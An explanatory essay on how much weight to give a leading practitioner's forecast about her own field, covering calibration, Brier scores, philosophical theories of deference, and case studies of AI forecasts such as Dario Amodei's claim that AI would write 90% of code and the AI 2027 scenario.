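# How much weight to give a leading expert's forecast about the near future of their own field

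## What it means to defer to an expert's forecast

To defer to an expert's forecast is to move one's own probability towards the expert's because the expert holds it. The shift can be zero, partial or complete. Philosophers who study knowledge and statisticians who study forecasting have written about deference, mostly with doctors, weather forecasters and court witnesses in mind. Practitioners' forecasts about the near future of their own field are a harder case. They are common in artificial intelligence (AI), where company heads and well-known researchers publicly predict dates for major milestones.

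Suppose a respected researcher says in an interview that her field has an 80% chance of reaching some milestone within two years. A listener can follow what she says but cannot check it, because her argument rests on unpublished results and her sense of which obstacles can usually be overcome. Before the interview, he would have put the chance at 20%. He has to make a decision that depends on whether the field reaches the milestone, so he needs an estimate now.

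Trusting an oncologist's reading of a scan is easier than trusting the researcher's forecast. The tumour is already there or it isn't, a biopsy can settle the matter within days, and the oncologist has learnt from the outcomes of a great many earlier scans. The researcher is predicting something that hasn't happened yet. She will find out in two years whether she was right, if her wording was precise enough to tell, and she may make only a dozen forecasts of that size in her career. She also has a stake in the field, whose funding and reputation depend partly on what outsiders expect of it.

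The philosopher Alvin Goldman defines an expert as someone with an extensive fund of true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions (the full definition is in Goldman (2001), *Experts*). The researcher surely has such a fund of beliefs about the present state of her field, but her standing as a researcher does not show that she can use them to predict when things will happen.

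### Terms for judging a forecast

The listener's 20% is his prior, the probability he held before hearing the expert. A prior can come from a base rate, which is how often similar forecasts have come true or similar events have happened. If eight of forty past "within two years" announcements by laboratory heads came true on time, the base rate would be 20%.

Psychologists call this way of forecasting the outside view. The forecaster sets the details aside and looks at how similar cases turned out. The inside view starts from the details, such as the remaining obstacles and the plan for each. The researcher speaks mostly from the inside view, and the listener has little except the outside view. The outside view is less objective than it sounds, because someone has to decide which cases count as similar. Forty announcements from a different industry might give a different figure.

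A forecaster is calibrated if her stated probabilities match how often events happen. For example, about 70% of the events to which she gives a 70% probability happen. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) defines calibration formally as the condition that, for every probability p the expert might report, the probability of the event given that report is p. A forecaster who always reports the base rate can be perfectly calibrated while giving no information beyond that rate. For that reason, *Are All Experts Equally Good?* (2018), a study of stock analysts' earnings estimates, distinguishes calibration from precision, which means justifiably giving probabilities far from 50%.

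The Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, rewards both. For each forecast one takes the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), squares it, and then averages the squares. Lower is better. Here are three invented forecasts, scored by hand:

| Forecast | Stated probability | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prototype works by June | 0.9 | 1 | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
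| The regulator approves it by December | 0.7 | 0 | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 |
| A rival sells one first | 0.2 | 0 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The sum is 0.54 and the Brier score is 0.18. Someone who said 50% each time would have scored 0.25, so this forecaster did somewhat better than that. If she had given the regulator 90% instead of 70%, her score would have been about 0.29, worse than saying 50% each time, because one confident miss can outweigh two good forecasts. Three forecasts are far too few to show whether she is calibrated.

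### Adopting the expert's number

The philosophical accounts of deference differ on how to treat a well-informed expert whom the listener knows to be optimistic. In its review of AI forecasts, *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours writes that the leaders of AI companies have the best view of the next generation of systems and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, but have historically been too optimistic. In a hypothetical case, a researcher gave each of ten earlier milestones an 80% chance of arriving on time, and five did.

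On the simplest account, deferring to an expert means adopting the expert's probability as your own when you learn it. Adam Elga's example in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007) is that if his local weather forecaster's probability for rain is 60%, then so is his. *Local and global deference* (Gallow 2023) writes the rule as a condition on the listener's probabilities before he hears the forecast: C(A | E(A) = n) = n. Here C is the listener's probability and E is the expert's, so the listener's probability for A, on the supposition that the expert's is n, is also n.

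If an expert is calibrated, events she gives a 60% chance happen about 60% of the time, so a listener who ignored her forecast would lose accuracy. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, admits that real experts are not perfectly calibrated, and says that to defer is to treat them as if they were. He defends this on practical grounds, because we usually don't know in which way an expert's probabilities differ from the frequencies, and adopting them should still be better than keeping our own.

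That defence fails for the optimistic researcher, because the listener knows which way she errs. Under the rule, he would be 80% confident whenever she is, though only five in ten of her past forecasts at 80% came true. Gallow's discussion allows an exception, since one should keep deferring only in light of "admissible" evidence, meaning evidence that leaves the expert worth deferring to. A record of optimism is not admissible in this sense, so once the listener has it, the rule gives him no probability to use.

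A looser rule, called Total Trust, does a little better. Dorst and colleagues proposed it, and *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) states it in terms of thresholds. For any t, a listener who learns that the expert's estimate is at least t should have an estimate of at least t. The listener can apply this separately to the event happening and to it not happening. The researcher is known to err on the side of optimism, so when she gives the event at least an 80% chance, the listener need not go that high. But if even she sees at least a 90% chance that it won't come within two years, the listener should be at least 90% confident that it won't.

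### More information, or better reasoning from it

Ned Hall, a philosopher who has written on chance and credence, distinguishes two reasons to adopt an expert's probability as one's own. She may have more information (Hall's "database expert"), or she may be better at judging what a given body of information supports (his "analyst expert"), and she can be either one without being the other.

*On Individual Risk* (Philip Dawid, 2014) describes an expert who differs from the listener only in having more information. She started with the same probabilities as he did and has since observed more, so he catches up by adopting her number. Dawid points out that before the listener consults such an expert, the average of the numbers he expects from her, weighted by how likely he thinks each one is, must equal his own current probability. If his current probability is 20%, and he thinks there is one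 chance in four that she will answer 80% and three in four that she will answer 0%, the average is 20%, as required. But if he is certain that she will answer 60% or more, because she always does, the average is at least 60%, and he cannot consistently plan to adopt whatever she says. A listener who can predict that the expert's number will be higher than his own does not regard her as merely better informed.

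The optimistic researcher therefore has a lot of useful information, but her judgment is doubtful, at least about dates. It makes sense to use her information but estimate the date by another method, except that she rarely shares it. Her unpublished results reach the listener only through her forecast, which also reflects her optimism, so he has to separate the two.

Alternatively, when the listener knows something the expert doesn't, he can follow Elga and defer to her conditional opinion, which is the probability she gives supposing that his extra information is true. Elga calls an adviser treated this way a guru. Here the extra information is the expert's own record, so the listener would ask her how likely the milestone is, supposing that only half of her earlier 80% forecasts came true. If she says 50%, he can use that. If she says that this time is different and stays at 80%, she may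 have a good reason or she may be repeating the bias, and it is hard to tell which from outside.

### Letting the expert's judgement replace one's own reasons

Linda Zagzebski goes further than the adoption rule. In *Epistemic Authority*, she holds that an authority's belief gives the listener "a reason that replaces other reasons the subject has". She calls this preemption and takes the model from Joseph Raz's theory of political authority. A driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it still has other considerations, such as being late and the price of a ticket, but they no longer count toward the decision. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes a companion condition, that the listener would have had reason to believe the opposite if the authority had believed it.

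The main argument for preemption comes from Raz and is based on track records. Suppose an expert answers 80 of a hundred yes-or-no questions correctly and a listener answers 60, with independent errors (the figures are only for illustration). They will disagree on about 44 questions, and the expert will be right on 32 of those. If the listener always follows her, he gets 80 right. If he weighs her view against his own and ends up overruling her on a random quarter of the disagreements, he loses eight correct answers and gains three, so his score falls to 75, closer to the 60 he would get alone.

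Zagzebski also describes an experiment in which subjects guess which of two lights will flash, and the green one flashes 75% of the time. Rats always choose green, so they are right 75% of the time. People tend to match the proportion by choosing green on three trials in four, which makes them right 62.5% of the time.

Less of this carries over to forecasts than one might think. The rats answer yes or no, while a forecaster states a probability. Anyone who announced "green, 100%" on every trial would have a Brier score of 0.25, worse than the roughly 0.19 for someone who said 75%. Raz's argument also applies only if no other relevant information is available, and a listener with a base rate and a record of past optimism has good information of that kind. Christoph Jäger, in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016), finds preemption especially troublesome where listener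 and authority hold graded attitudes that lean the same way, and forecasts consist of graded attitudes. Even Arnon Keren, who accepts preemption, argues in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014) that authority over belief differs too much from political authority for Zagzebski's justification to work.

Jennifer Lackey rejects the view outright, and several of her objections apply strongly to forecasts (the full set is in Lackey (2018), *Experts and Peer Disagreement*). If two authorities contradict each other, preemption gives the listener no way to choose between them, because choosing requires weighing one against the other. If an authority says something absurd, the listener can recognise the absurdity only by using the background knowledge he has just set aside. Zagzebski answers that a doctor can lose her authority by giving outrageous advice, such as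 an order to take 4,000 pills an hour. Lackey replies that checking an authority's claim against what one already knows is a form of weighing. Raz's arithmetic shows at most that the expert's view should usually prevail, which it could do by outweighing the listener's reasons without replacing them. Following the expert except when her claim is highly doubtful would also work better than always following her.

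The optimistic researcher's case shows how coarse preemption is. If the listener accepts her as an authority on the milestone, he adopts her 80% forecast and no longer counts her record of five in ten among his reasons. If the record persuades him that she is not an authority, he relies on what he already knows and loses the benefit of her unpublished results. A defender could say that she is an authority on what works in her laboratory but not on dates. That seems to me the right description of many practitioners, but it leaves the listener without an authority on the date, which is what he wanted to know.

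### The expert as adviser

Lackey herself proposes that experts are always advisers, whose testimony is evidence to be weighed with everything else the listener knows. Her model is the courtroom, where experts testify for both sides and the jurors weigh the whole body of evidence. Jurors aren't told to treat one expert's word as decisive, and doing so would leave them little to decide.

Statisticians have a formal version of this, which Roussos calls supra-Bayesianism. The listener treats "she said 80%" as a fact about the world and updates on it by Bayes' rule:

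P(milestone | she said 80%) = P(she said 80% | milestone) × P(milestone) / P(she said 80%)

This method lets the listener account for the researcher's optimism. If she would have said 80% whether or not the milestone was coming, her forecast is no evidence and he stays at 20%. If she says 80% noticeably more often when the milestone is close, he raises his estimate, though perhaps not by much. Roussos objects that the method requires too much of real people, who have no settled opinion on how likely an expert is to give exactly a 30% chance of a hurricane in London. He also finds it odd that an ignorant listener's prior should still affect the result when the expert is reliable. Both objections are strongest when the expert is close to ideal, and the extra work is worthwhile when the expert has a known bias.

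The adoption rule then becomes one end of a scale. In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), each expert has a calibration coefficient. A listener who has only the expert's forecast adopts it unchanged if her coefficient is 1. A coefficient below 1 means she is overconfident, so the listener makes her forecast less extreme. *Learning from Experts* (2008) reports a similar idea from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who calls an expert "probability calibrated" when the decision-maker would adopt her opinion as his own.

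*Are All Experts Equally Good?* is encouraging about such corrections, since a systematic bias is easy to observe and remove. But stock analysts repeatedly estimate the same kind of quantity, while the researcher has made at most ten forecasts. 80,000 Hours treats company leaders as advisers and corrects their forecasts by judgement, concluding that progress will most likely be slower than they expect, but maybe only by a few years.

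The adviser view works best for the case of the optimistic researcher, because it lets the listener consider both the researcher's knowledge and her record, but it doesn't specify how much weight to give each. Lackey's suggestions for recognising a good adviser, which include clear explanation, attentive listening and open-mindedness, are also of limited help, because a researcher can have all these qualities and still be wrong by three years.

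### What a novice can go on

Goldman asks how a novice could justifiably trust one expert over another, and lists five sources of evidence. Some are much more useful than others for judging a forecast.

- The experts' arguments are often public, in essays and interviews. Many of the premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot establish whether they are true. He can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, which is some sign of superior expertise. Goldman warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice in debate.
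- Agreement from other experts is easy to find and easy to overcount (the reason is below).
- Appraisals by other experts, including degrees and appointments, are available too, but they certify skill in research. 80,000 Hours notes that forecasting AI progress takes a different set of skills.
- Interests and biases are among the easier things for an outsider to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder to see.
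- Past track records may be the novice's best evidence, in Goldman's view, where he can get them.

On agreement, Goldman's point is a piece of probability. Let X and Y be two experts who both believe a hypothesis H. The strength of their joint testimony is the ratio of its probability if H is true to its probability if H is false, and that ratio splits into two factors:

[P(X believes H | H) / P(X believes H | not H)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, and H) / P(Y believes H | X does, and not H)]

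If Y is as likely to agree with X when H is false as when H is true, the second factor is 1 and Y's agreement adds nothing. This can happen even if Y does not simply copy X. For example, forecasts from five researchers in one laboratory who have seen and discussed the same internal results may be little more informative than a forecast from one of them.

A novice who cannot judge claims in a field would seem unable to judge an expert's track record, since that requires knowing whether past claims were correct. Goldman's solution is that a claim only experts can assess now may become one that novices can check later. Only an astronomer could work out today that there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in the street there can check on the day. Forecasts have this advantage over most expert testimony, because a novice can score a clearly worded forecast himself once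 the date arrives.

However, a listener needs enough past forecasts to judge an expert by them. *The emergent basis of expert trust* uses a large set of real human probability judgements to simulate communities in which agents gradually give more weight to peers who outperform them. The agents learn whom to trust, and they learn faster when they share reputations. A listener judging one researcher on a handful of multi-year forecasts has far less to learn from. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues for giving up Goldman's problem altogether. That looks too pessimistic for forecasts, but because individual records are thin, there is good reason to pool them and ask how practitioners as a class have done.

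The listener therefore starts by establishing what the expert actually forecast. He then considers what practitioners know about their field's future, which incentives bias their public statements, and how earlier forecasts turned out, first in other technologies and then in AI. Only then can he calculate how far to move his own estimate toward the expert's, first in general and then for Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's forecast about an AI system that builds its own successor.

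## Establishing what the expert has forecast

People often first encounter an expert's forecast in a headline or a short clip. To use it, they have to turn it into a claim that can prove true or false. This means finding the original words and writing down the event, the date, the probability and any conditions. They also need resolution criteria, which are rules set in advance for deciding whether the forecast came true.

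Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, told the US government in March 2025 that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Later that year Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make the claim checkable.

Defining the forecast event took the most work. Anthropic had described systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. When jessicata, who collects and grades AI predictions every year on the forum LessWrong, listed this prediction, one reader complained that it sounds like a promise of Nobel-level discoveries. Such discoveries take years, but Anthropic mentions only tasks lasting hours, days or weeks. Redwood Research replaced the comparison with abilities that people can check. Powerful AI should be able to automate AI research almost completely, as well as most remote scientific work and most remote white-collar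 jobs. If AI systems obviously can't do these things by the start of July 2027, Redwood Research will count the forecast as false.

Anthropic gave no probability. "We expect" suggests more than 50%, but the company and its chief executive have used "could" elsewhere, which might mean 25%. Redwood Research settled on a reading of about 50%. The choice matters because, if the forecast turns out wrong, its Brier score will be much worse at 90% than at 50%.

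### Forecasts, goals, warnings and scenarios

A forecast is a statement about how likely something is, whereas a goal is something the speaker is trying to bring about. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was working on coding agents (programs that write and run code on their own), and guessed that AI would write most of the code for those efforts within 12 to 18 months. jessicata lists the remark as a prediction, but only the guess is one. The first half describes what Meta wants to build. Companies announce targets that their own staff think they will probably miss, so a listener learns little from a target date until someone attaches a probability to it.

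A warning means that something is likely enough to prepare for, which can be true even when the probability is only 10%. Anthropic's 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems able to design their own successors "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". If no such system exists in 2035, that alone will not make the warning false.

A scenario describes one course of events in detail. The same essay describes three: progress stalls, progress compounds while humans still choose the direction, or AI systems build their successors without help. Anthropic adds that it thinks a stall is unlikely and that the evidence points to the second scenario. Those two judgements are forecasts, although vague ones, and the listener can hold the company to them, but not to the scenarios.

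### Median dates and most likely dates

Forecasters who give a year may mean the median, by which they think the event has a 50% chance of having happened, or the mode, the single most likely year. Here is an invented forecast for some milestone:

| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 30% |
| 2028 | 15% | 45% |
| 2029 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45% (under 10% in any one year) | 100% |

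The most likely year (the mode) is 2027, though it has only a one in five chance, and the median is 2029. A milestone can be decades late but can't arrive before today, so the median is often later than the mode.

Readers have confused the dates in *AI 2027* with its authors' median forecasts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published this detailed scenario of AI progress in April 2025. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they saw a lack of good scenarios that play events all the way through. The scenario reaches its main milestones in 2027, the year its authors thought most likely. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches human experts at nearly all mental work, were later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*,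 Daniel Kokotajlo's median at publication was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when the group began drafting. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the post that launched the scenario, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The Guardian and other newspapers later compared the old mode with new medians and reported a large delay. By January 2026 Lifland's median was January 2035, which is about eight years later than 2027 but less than four years later than his own earlier median. Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030. The group admits that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently.

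A reader can therefore grade *AI 2027* in two ways. Read as a dated forecast, "AGI in 2027" fails if 2027 ends without AGI. Read as a modal scenario, it can be graded by comparing its pace with actual progress. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) found that quantitative measures had moved at about 65% of the predicted speed. The second method is fairer to what the forecasters meant, but it is also more forgiving, because a scenario that runs late still gets most of the credit. In this case, the forecasters also graded their own work. Neither method gives their probability for a particular year, which a reader planning for that year needs.

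### Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code

On 10 March 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, where his host asked whether AI would help people do more or leave them on a sofa collecting a basic income. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2025), Amodei described a world where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes essentially all of it, though programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the overall design decisions.

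The date is clear enough, since the six months ended on 10 September 2025. He set no condition and gave no probability for this claim, though a few minutes earlier he had said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners across many fields within two to four years. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written in October 2025, proposes reading "three to six months" as a median of about four and a half months, and so perhaps a 65% chance by month six.

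It is much less clear whose code he meant. The question was about jobs in general and he said "the code" without a qualifier, so most listeners would have taken him to mean all code. But he introduced the claim with "what we are finding", which could refer to Anthropic's own experience. Redwood Research graded the forecast for Anthropic alone, which it considered the charitable reading. One of jessicata's readers doubted that this was charitable, because AI may write a larger share of the code at firms that do routine work. jessicata preferred to judge the forecast by the code that large technology companies merge, meaning the code they accept into their shared codebase.

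The evidence for these readings is uneven. The Information asked Claude about the all-code-everywhere reading soon after the deadline, and Claude graded the forecast "F" based on industry surveys, but a chatbot's grade is weak evidence. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a study in the journal *Science*. That study is stronger evidence, but it covers only functions in one programming language by US developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Amplifying (2026) counted public pull requests (proposed changes to a program) marked as involving an AI tool, so it left out any unmarked use. The company figures come from the companies themselves, except for Redwood Research's estimate for Anthropic, which rests partly on private conversations with employees. TechSpot reports Google's figure.

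| Whose code | Nearest figure to the deadline | Latest figure found | Grade at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code everywhere | Claude's estimate for The Information: 40% of all code, 20–25% of code in production. Study cited by Nolan: 29% of Python functions | Amplifying, August 2026: Claude Code alone marks 18% of 600 recent pull requests (not comparable) | False by a wide margin |
| Anthropic | Redwood Research, October 2025: about 50% of merged lines | Anthropic, May 2026: over 80% of merged lines | False |
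| Leading technology firms | TechSpot: 50% at Google in late 2025. Nolan: about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025 | TechSpot: 75% at Google in 2026 | False |

The forecast failed under all three readings. It comes closest if one counts all useful code at Anthropic, including single-use scripts. On that count, Redwood Research thought the share in October 2025 was probably nearer 90% than 50%. Its resolution criteria call for some caution because it wrote them after the deadline and had expected the forecast to fail. But the criteria were fairly generous, since they counted merged code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

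A listener who ignored Amodei would also have been wrong, at least about Anthropic. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged there before February 2025, and over 80% fifteen months later. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose author had saved the forecast for a year expecting to laugh at it, concludes that Amodei was wrong mainly in oversimplifying.

Amodei has mostly described the forecast as correct. In September 2025 he put Claude's share of Anthropic's code at "70, 80, 90%". In October he told the businessman Marc Benioff that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some of its customers. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all Anthropic's code, he answered "on many teams" and said it was not uniform. In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel "that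 happened, at least at some places", and called 90% of lines "a very weak criterion". That winter an Anthropic spokesperson gave Nolan a company-wide figure of 70–90%.

He also complained that people had taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would lose their jobs. The complaint is fair, because in the transcript he says that programmers would still be needed. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says AI now writes over 90% of the code behind Claude* (2026) quotes a later remark in which he says that at 90% "you need just as many software engineers". But the transcript does not support his narrowing of "the code" to "some places".

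### Lines of code and programming work

Outsiders can't check the laboratories' figures, and each company decides for itself what counts as written by AI. Employees may not know the figure either. One Anthropic employee said at a conference that it was 90% for the whole company, which Redwood Research now considers plainly false. Redwood trusts precise statements in Anthropic's system cards (the technical documents that accompany a new model) much more than executives' offhand remarks.

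Even an accurate count of the merged lines written by AI would not measure how much programming work it does. Patel pointed out to Amodei that compilers, which translate a programmer's code into machine instructions, already write all the lines in one sense. Amodei agreed and described a series of progressively harder tests: AI writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of engineers' whole tasks, including setting up systems and testing, then all of those tasks. He placed a fall in demand for engineers later still.

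Thomas Kwa, of the AI measurement group METR, has estimated how far apart lines and output are. In a note that gives his own opinion, Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as they did before AI agents. His simplest model treats research output as a product of coding and everything else:

output = (code)^β × (other work)^(1−β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. If the other work stays the same, eight times the code multiplies output by 8^0.5, or about 2.8. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. If it uses 1.83 times as many, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the real increase in code is about 4.4 times and output only roughly doubles. His central estimate for the output multiplier is 2.5. Anthropic agrees that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the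 gain in productivity.

### How forecasts change in the retelling

The definition of what was forecast can change after the deadline. The sign is a qualifier that wasn't in the original forecast, such as Amodei's "on many teams", or a percentage someone gives without stating what it is a percentage of. The Decoder (2026) reported in a headline that Claude writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, but the article itself gives over 80%, for code going into production. Both numbers come from Anthropic, and the higher one is an estimate by its leaders that includes scripts and experimental code.

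When people repeat a forecast, "could" and "may" tend to become "will". Business Insider's report of the March 2025 event, which Daring Fireball quotes, opened with the claim that AI "could" be writing all code in a year. This was the less certain half of what Amodei had said, and Redwood Research notes that people often repeat it as something he expected.

Speakers and listeners also confuse what AI can do with what people use it for. jessicata's list has an example of each. Emad Mostaque predicted that AI would "be able to" do any screen-based job better, faster and cheaper by the following year, while an anonymous poster predicted that an AI agent called Manus would replace half of all white-collar jobs after six more months of improvement. Mostaque's forecast could come true in a year when nobody loses a job. Amodei's forecast was about use, since he said that AI would be *writing* 90%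 of the code, so it would not be correct just because the models were capable of writing that much. He told Patel that large companies adopt even easy tools more slowly than individuals do, because of legal and security checks.

Readers can easily lose track of a forecast's conditions. Anthropic writes that in 2027 AI systems could do tasks that take a person weeks "if this trend holds", but a summary may keep only the year. jessicata listed a prediction by the research group Forethought under 2035 until a reader pointed out that the group had meant a century of progress in the decade after transformative AI arrives, whenever that is. Conditions about a slowdown need particular care because the forecaster may help cause one. Anthropic says it would expect to slow or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

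When an expert gives an event an 80% chance "if progress is not slowed", and the listener thinks there is a 70% chance of no slowdown, the listener's overall probability for the event is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, plus the chance that a slowdown comes and the event happens anyway. If a slowdown comes, the forecast counts neither for nor against the expert. If the expert first mentions the condition after missing the date, the forecast still counts as a miss.

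### A checklist, and a rule for vague remarks

1. Find the transcript or the original text, and read the question the expert was answering.
2. Decide whether the remark is a forecast, a goal, a warning or a scenario.
3. Describe the event so that a stranger could check it, including whose activity it covers and whether it concerns ability or use.
4. Write down the last day on which it can come true. If the expert gave only a year, find out whether it is a median or a mode.
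5. Record the expert's probability. If there is none, write down a range that fits the words, and label it as a guess.
6. List the conditions.
7. Do all this before the deadline, and keep the result.

If a remark is still vague after all seven steps, the listener can grade it under each reasonable reading. If the grades agree, he can use the result, as with Amodei's 90%. If they disagree, he leaves the remark out of the expert's record. He would leave out Elon Musk's forecast that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within a year, because AI systems already beat everyone at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy. If the listener has to act before the deadline, he should assume only the weakest claim that the words clearly support. Musk's remark clearly supports little more than the claim that Musk expects fast progress.

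## What practitioners know about their field's future, and where they err

Once the listener has a claim he can check, he can ask whether the researcher is in a position to know. This section assumes that she reports exactly what she believes, although rewards for bold forecasts may affect what she says in public. She can still be wrong, but an outsider can predict some of her errors well enough to allow for them.

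### When experience makes judgement reliable

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition. The environment must be regular, meaning that signs visible now go with particular outcomes later, and the professional must have had enough practice, with feedback, to learn those signs. The two had expected to disagree, because Kahneman had spent his career running experiments in which intuitive judgements often went wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders who act on the first plan that comes to mind and seldom need a second.

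Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Klein's colleagues found that these nurses could detect a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive, though at first they couldn't explain how. Infected babies show early signs, and the nurses had seen many cases. Stock traders also get plenty of practice, but if public information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

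An expert's confidence doesn't reveal whether the conditions hold. People feel sure when their evidence fits together, so several weak reports that repeat one another can produce a strong conviction. Feedback can also mislead when experts influence the outcomes they predict. One early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, without washing his hands between patients, and so infected them. Similarly, a laboratory head who predicts rapid progress and raises money on the prediction helps bring about the progress that follows, so that progress is perhaps weaker evidence of her foresight than she thinks.

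A machine-learning researcher meets both conditions for some of her judgements. She may run several experiments a week, guess each time whether a change will help, and find out within days whether she was right. After a few years she should have a good sense of what is worth trying. But she has had almost no practice predicting the year her field will reach a milestone, and the methods behind the last decade's progress may not drive progress in the next.

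Kahneman and Klein think professionals are typically expert at some of their tasks and not at others, which they call "fractionated expertise." Auditors may be good at checking accounts receivable but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Someone who has seen a researcher correctly predict the results of many experiments can easily come to trust her predictions of when advances will happen, without evidence that she is good at predicting timing.

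The two conditions apply to intuition, but a forecast can also rest on calculation. If a published measure of performance has risen steadily for years, anyone, including the listener, can extend the line, which is called trend extrapolation. The researcher improves on this only if she knows something about why the line will flatten or steepen.

### Political experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the first large test of expert forecasts in politics and economics, published in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014). WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* gives a figure of more than 82,000, probably because it counts each of the three probabilities in an answer separately.

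In *Expert Political Judgment*, Collins describes how experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The experts, who typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience, barely did better than someone who knew nothing and gave each outcome a third of the points. They did about as well outside their speciality as inside it, and their knowledge of a subject raised their confidence more than their accuracy.

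In a later study, *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write that the experts behind Tetlock's 2005 results had trouble beating base rates for changes of leader, policy and economic indicators. They add that the results did not support the common summary that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts. The experts also had little reason to try hard, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and there were no public winners or losers.

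The economist Bryan Caplan also objects that the test made guessing look better than it was. The questions were hard, and offering only three answers ruled out absurd predictions such as growth of a million per cent. Open questions, he argues, would have shown how much the experts knew. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, grants that the experts did far better than the Berkeley undergraduates who took the same test, but he thinks the proper comparison is simple extrapolation, and they did poorly against it. That is also the right comparison for the listener, who can extrapolate for himself and so doesn't need to know whether the researcher beats a student.

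Accuracy did vary with how the experts thought. Those who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called "foxes", were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who applied a single big theory to everything. When events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount Bayes' rule required, given what they had said earlier, and hedgehogs by 19%. Hedgehogs also predicted too much change, according to LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*. Practitioners often become famous by backing one idea for years before others accept it, so hedgehogs may be overrepresented among the best-known names in a field.

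It is unclear how far these results apply to technology. Politicians react to each other, and often to forecasts about them, while a research field has more steady and measurable quantities. Still, the results put the burden on the researcher to show that she can beat a simple rule.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

Superforecasters are generalists selected for their record of accuracy on short-range questions, mostly about politics and economics. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock helped to lead, picked the top 2% of its volunteers each year during a forecasting tournament that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011. They stayed accurate in later years, so they had not simply been lucky.

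In November 2013 the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius wrote that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30% better than the average for intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages. If generalists with a search engine can forecast better than specialists who have secret information, the listener has little reason to give the researcher's forecast more weight because the researcher has unpublished results.

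The evidence does not fully support this claim. The closest published comparison is by Seth Goldstein, the tournament's manager, who compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with an internal prediction market in which analysts traded on the same 139 questions. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, of the forecasting company Good Judgment, confirm that the project's best method was 34.7% more accurate than the market. But they also confirm that its forecasts came from both ordinary volunteers and superforecasters, and that no one has directly compared superforecasters with the analysts.

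The research consultancy Arb found a larger problem, which is that the two sides combined their forecasts differently (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022, *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*). The project gave more weight to people with good records and then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 1, while the analysts had only a market with few trades. Tetlock and colleagues credit statistical combination with a 35% improvement over plain averaging in the project's own experiments, about the size of the whole gap. The analysts' market did some combining of its own, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but the difference in method could plausibly explain most of the gap.

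When Arb compared the volunteers' market with the analysts' market, the two performed about equally. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), which Arb's founders wrote for the think tank IFP, reports that the volunteers' advantage in a fair comparison was 10% and not statistically significant. A plain average of the volunteers' forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market.

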